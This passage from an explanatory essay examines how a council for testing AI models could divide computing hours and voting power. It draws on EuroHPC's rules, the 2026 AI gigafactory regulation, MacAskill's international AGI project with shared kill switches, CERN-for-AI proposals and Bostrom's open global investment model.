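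A developer with a site like that would be unlikely to join a council for the computing hours. It would care more about how the other members used their hours, since they might look for faults in its models. C may own no processors, so the hours could be its main reason to join.

### Dividing 100,000 hours

Voting rights over the rules for the shared processors can be set separately from shares of computing time. A could receive 40 per cent of the hours, in line with its payments, but have only one vote in five on what members may use them for. The others could then stop A from using its hours for its products.

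The table shows three ways to divide the hours. The last splits 20,000 hours equally among G, U and C and divides the other 80,000 by funding.

| Member | By funding | Equally | With 20,000 reserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40,000 | 20,000 | 32,000 |
| B | 30,000 | 20,000 | 24,000 |
| G | 15,000 | 20,000 | 18,667 |
| U | 10,000 | 20,000 | 14,667 |
| C | 5,000 | 20,000 | 10,667 |

If the council divides the hours by funding, C can't run the 6,000-hour test at all. With the reserve, C can run it once, while A can run it five times instead of six and B four times instead of five. Together the members can run 15 tests instead of 14, and U and C could run another by combining their leftover hours.

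A could fairly call the reserve a subsidy, because A would get 800 hours for each percentage point of the budget it pays, while C would get 2,133. But A has plenty of processors elsewhere, and it would benefit from C's tests if C had to share the results. The reserve therefore seems reasonable at this size, though A would have more reason to complain if the council kept increasing it.

The members shouldn't vote again each year on how to divide the hours, because a majority could overturn any division at the next vote. Suppose each member has one vote and starts with an equal share of the hours. A, B and G could vote to take 33,333 hours each and leave U and C with nothing. U and C could then offer G 50,000 hours and keep 25,000 each, which all three would prefer. A and B could then offer U 40,000, and so on.

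Requiring four votes wouldn't solve the problem, since B, G, U and C could still divide A's hours among themselves. The formula should therefore be one of the charter's protected clauses, which only a unanimous vote can change. It could still use each year's payments, so that shares changed with members' contributions. If members couldn't agree on the budget, the previous year's shares would apply. Any hours that a member hadn't booked a month ahead would go to whoever had a test ready.

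### The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, or EuroHPC, is a public body through which the EU and participating countries buy and run supercomputers. Its 2021 founding regulation requires the governing board to seek consensus first. If that fails, the European Commission casts half of the votes as a single block for the EU. How the countries divide the other half depends on the decision.

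| Decision | How the countries' votes count | What a proposal needs |
|---|---|---|
| Membership, administrative budget, director, rules for using the EU's hours | Equally | The EU and at least half of the countries' votes |
| Plans for buying machines, choice of host | EU member states only | The EU and 55 per cent of those states, with 65 per cent of their population |
| Tenders for a particular machine, or its transfer or sale | By contribution to that machine | 75 per cent of all votes |
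| Research programmes | Equally, then a second vote among EU member states | The EU and 55 per cent of the countries' votes, then the same double majority as for buying machines |

Absent members' votes count towards the total under the equal-vote and 75 per cent rules, so staying away has the same effect as voting no. The EU has a veto over everything on the list. Under the 75 per cent rule, a country also has a veto if it pays more than half of what the countries contribute to a machine, because the EU and the remaining countries then hold less than 75 per cent of the votes. This veto makes sense because the decision concerns a machine the country helped pay for.

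Contributions in kind count towards those votes only if an independent expert or auditor certifies their value in advance. The example council would need the same safeguard if A supplied processors instead of money. Otherwise, if processor hours cost A half the market price, A could value them at the full price and claim credit for twice what it spent.

Private members have no votes, although they are expected under the regulation to contribute at least €900 million. Their chairs attend board meetings as observers. This arrangement is only weak evidence that A and B would pay without voting, because the private members are industry associations and much of their contribution consists of costs that companies bear in projects EuroHPC helps to fund.

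### How EuroHPC awards access

Shares of computing time match financial contributions more closely than shares of votes do. The EU's share of the hours on a machine is proportional to what it paid, up to 50 per cent for the most powerful supercomputers and 35 per cent for mid-range ones. The rest goes to the host country or to the group of countries that paid for the machine together, and the group decides how to divide it.

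Researchers apply for the EU's hours through open calls, and their peers review the proposals. Public users and companies working on EU-funded research pay nothing. Most of those who get free time must share what they learn, but small companies developing their own products are exempt. Other commercial users pay market prices and can have at most 20 per cent of the EU's hours, which is at most a tenth of the time on any machine.

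The EU can also ask the executive director for direct access in an emergency, without waiting for a call or a board vote. The example council could set aside 6,000 hours in the same way and release them to U for a repeat test as soon as two members issued an urgent warning. If no one issued a warning by the last quarter of the year, the hours would go back to the members.

Peer review is better than voting at finding good uses for computing hours, but it favours applicants who already know how to write a strong proposal, so U would probably beat C most of the time. EuroHPC's board monitors which countries and kinds of user get the EU's hours, and can reallocate time or propose training for those who need it. A simpler option for a small council would be to keep C's reserve out of the competition.

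### What the AI amendments changed

The Council of the European Union (2024) drew up changes to the access rules for supercomputers designed for AI, but did not change the voting rules. The changes made testing and evaluating large general-purpose models one of the machines' main purposes and required dedicated access for start-ups and small companies. Only projects for "trustworthy and ethical" AI in line with EU values can apply, which gives whoever interprets that condition a good deal of influence.

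The next amendment, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), did change the voting. It added AI "gigafactories", sites intended to have at least three to four times as many advanced processors as Europe's most powerful existing AI facilities. A consortium, which can include private companies, builds and runs each one. The EU pays up to 17 per cent of the capital cost of the computing equipment, participating countries must together at least match that, and both receive computing time in proportion to what they pay. If the EU pays 17 per cent and the countries together pay the same, the consortium gets about two thirds of the computing time.

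The new voting rules change how much say each country has over the use of the EU's computing hours, though the Council of the European Union (2025), in an earlier note on the draft, described them as an adjustment to the board's new tasks. For ordinary supercomputers, each participating country has an equal vote on the rules for using those hours. For gigafactories, the rules need a double majority of EU member states. Germany, with its larger population, therefore counts for more than Malta, and Norway and Iceland, which participate in EuroHPC but aren't in the EU, lose their vote on the gigafactory rules.

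The EU still has half of the board's votes, even though it pays for at most 17 per cent of the equipment. But those votes don't control the consortium's daily operations. A separate body of public funders must approve a few matters in advance: access agreements with foreign entities that raise security concerns, major changes in ownership or finances, and significant changes of purpose. The board's decisions about that body use votes by contribution, with the 75 per cent threshold.

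This arrangement could suit a testing council that can't afford its own processors. The regulation lets the EU buy a guaranteed amount of computing time instead of owning equipment, and the example council could buy hours from A in the same way. It would need a guarantee that A couldn't cancel those hours when the council was testing A's own model. It would also need a yearly audit of how members used their hours, as EuroHPC requires of the organisations that host its machines.

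### An Intelsat for AI

Some proposals go much further and would have countries build advanced AI together. The philosopher William MacAskill describes one in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries important to the chip supply: Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. Outside the project, members would stop training the most advanced models for AI research.

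MacAskill models the project's voting rules on Intelsat's. The United States would own 52 per cent of the project and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries "in good standing", which have agreed not to train frontier models, and the project would sell the remaining 23 per cent in stages. Countries would vote in proportion to their shares, while companies could buy shares but not vote.

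Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States could block such a decision but would need the support of five other founders to pass one.

The draft treaty attached to the plan leaves out the founders' separate agreement. This omission could matter if companies bought the whole 23 per cent and the project counted only voting shares. The United States would then have 52 of the 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, which would be enough to make the major decisions alone too.

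Physical control would be shared more equally than votes. Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allows it, each founder would also hold part of the models' encrypted parameters, and nobody could unlock the parameters without two thirds of the founders. These measures are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project once it has built AGI.

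MacAskill doesn't specify how many founders must act together to use a kill switch. Suppose each of the nine has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly trying to use it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of a mistaken shutdown that year would be 37 per cent if one founder could shut the project down, and 7 per cent if it took two. Before a testing council gives every member a way to stop the processors, it should consider how many members must act together to do so.

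The plan treats countries with little computing power differently depending on what else they have. The Netherlands would be a founder because it is essential to making chips. A country in good standing with no such advantage would get cheap but restricted access to the models, the right to trade in AI products, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. A country that kept training frontier models without permission would lose all AI-related trade.

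A seat on the board would require more than 1 per cent of the investment. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, so a seat on a project of that size would cost over $10 billion. Most poor countries would therefore receive money but have no seat.

MacAskill concedes that the choice of founders is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to give other countries any real control. The plan's other acknowledged risks include slow decisions, weaker security from involving more countries, and too much power in one project. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) addresses the risk of slow decisions by limiting other countries' influence to a few decisions. Forethought describes the work as unfinished and doesn't currently plan to continue it.

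It is doubtful that the United States would accept even these limits. It would gain foreign talent, a more secure supply of chips and help with the costs, but it already has most of the world's AI computing power. MacAskill thinks other countries could put more pressure on it if governments came to believe that AGI was close. The plan would also be a poor model for a testing council, because the largest owner could decide alone which routine tests to run.

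### A CERN for AI

Proposals for a "CERN for AI" usually offer more to countries without processors, but people use the phrase for different things. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) identifies five concepts and finds no consistent view of what form such a body should take or what it should do.

European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen compared the gigafactories to CERN when she announced them in Paris in February 2025. A Commission spokeswoman told Swissinfo that the comparison was symbolic and that Switzerland, where CERN has its laboratory, might have no part in the project (*Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’*). The 2026 regulation allows companies from outside countries to take part, in principle without the usual restrictions if their government has signed a cooperation agreement. Even so, the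 gigafactories have little in common with CERN, because a consortium runs and mostly pays for each site.

The version Chatham House discusses is closer to a testing council. It would be a public institute for AI safety research with its own data centres, open to researchers from countries that lack computing power. If it copied CERN's voting rule, each of those countries would also have an equal vote.

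The countries that paid most might object to equal votes because the others could vote themselves all the computing time. In the example council, G, U and C could take all 100,000 hours by three votes to two. A protected formula would prevent this by keeping members' hours out of the vote, and members could still have equal votes on policy.

Another objection is cost, since AI chips are expensive and in short supply. Chatham House replies that an AI institute could grow faster than CERN because it can add processors in small batches. CERN's largest particle accelerator took more than 10,000 scientists and engineers a decade to design and build. An AI institute could start with a modest number of processors and expand if its tests proved useful.

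The institute's dependence on AI companies is harder to overcome. Processors are of little use for testing a frontier model if its developer won't let the institute run it, and developers may fear that a copy could leak. In the example council, U could have 14,667 hours and be unable to use any of them to test A's newest model. The hours should therefore come with guaranteed access to models. A could keep part of the encryption key, so that nobody could run or copy the model without that part. But if A refused to unlock the model for a test, that would count as refusing access.

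Chatham House also warns of capture by large technology companies and of rivalry between the United States and China, where most leading developers are based. CERN's structure may help against capture, but it would help less with the rivalry, because an institute would probably have no access to the best models of either country if that country refused to join.

### Wide shareholding

Private companies could instead keep building AI while investors around the world buy shares in them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this "open global investment". His paper *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) argues that this model is very imperfect but more practical and inclusive than the main alternatives, especially if AGI arrives soon. It relies on existing companies and property law, so governments wouldn't have to negotiate a new institution first. They would still regulate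 the companies, but would also make it harder for any government to seize them.

A country with no processors could buy shares and receive part of the profits. It could also vote at shareholders' meetings, but its number of votes would depend on the kind of shares it bought. Wide ownership spreads control only if the votes are widely held too. Suppose investors around the world own 60 per cent of a company through shares with one vote each, while its founders own 40 per cent through shares with ten votes each. The founders would have 87 per cent of the votes.

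Poor countries could afford few shares of either kind. The model's defenders can reply that these countries would have even less influence over a project owned by one government or a few private investors, and that charities or public funds could buy shares for them. This reply is fair if the realistic alternative is an American national project, but less convincing if the alternative is a CERN for AI, which would give a poor member state a vote without requiring it to buy shares.

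Shares also don't come with computing time. If C owned 5 per cent of A, it could vote for A's directors but would still need processors and permission to test A's models. Shareholders couldn't overrule the company's home government either. Owning shares in Anthropic would have done little to help British testers keep their access to its new model in September 2026.
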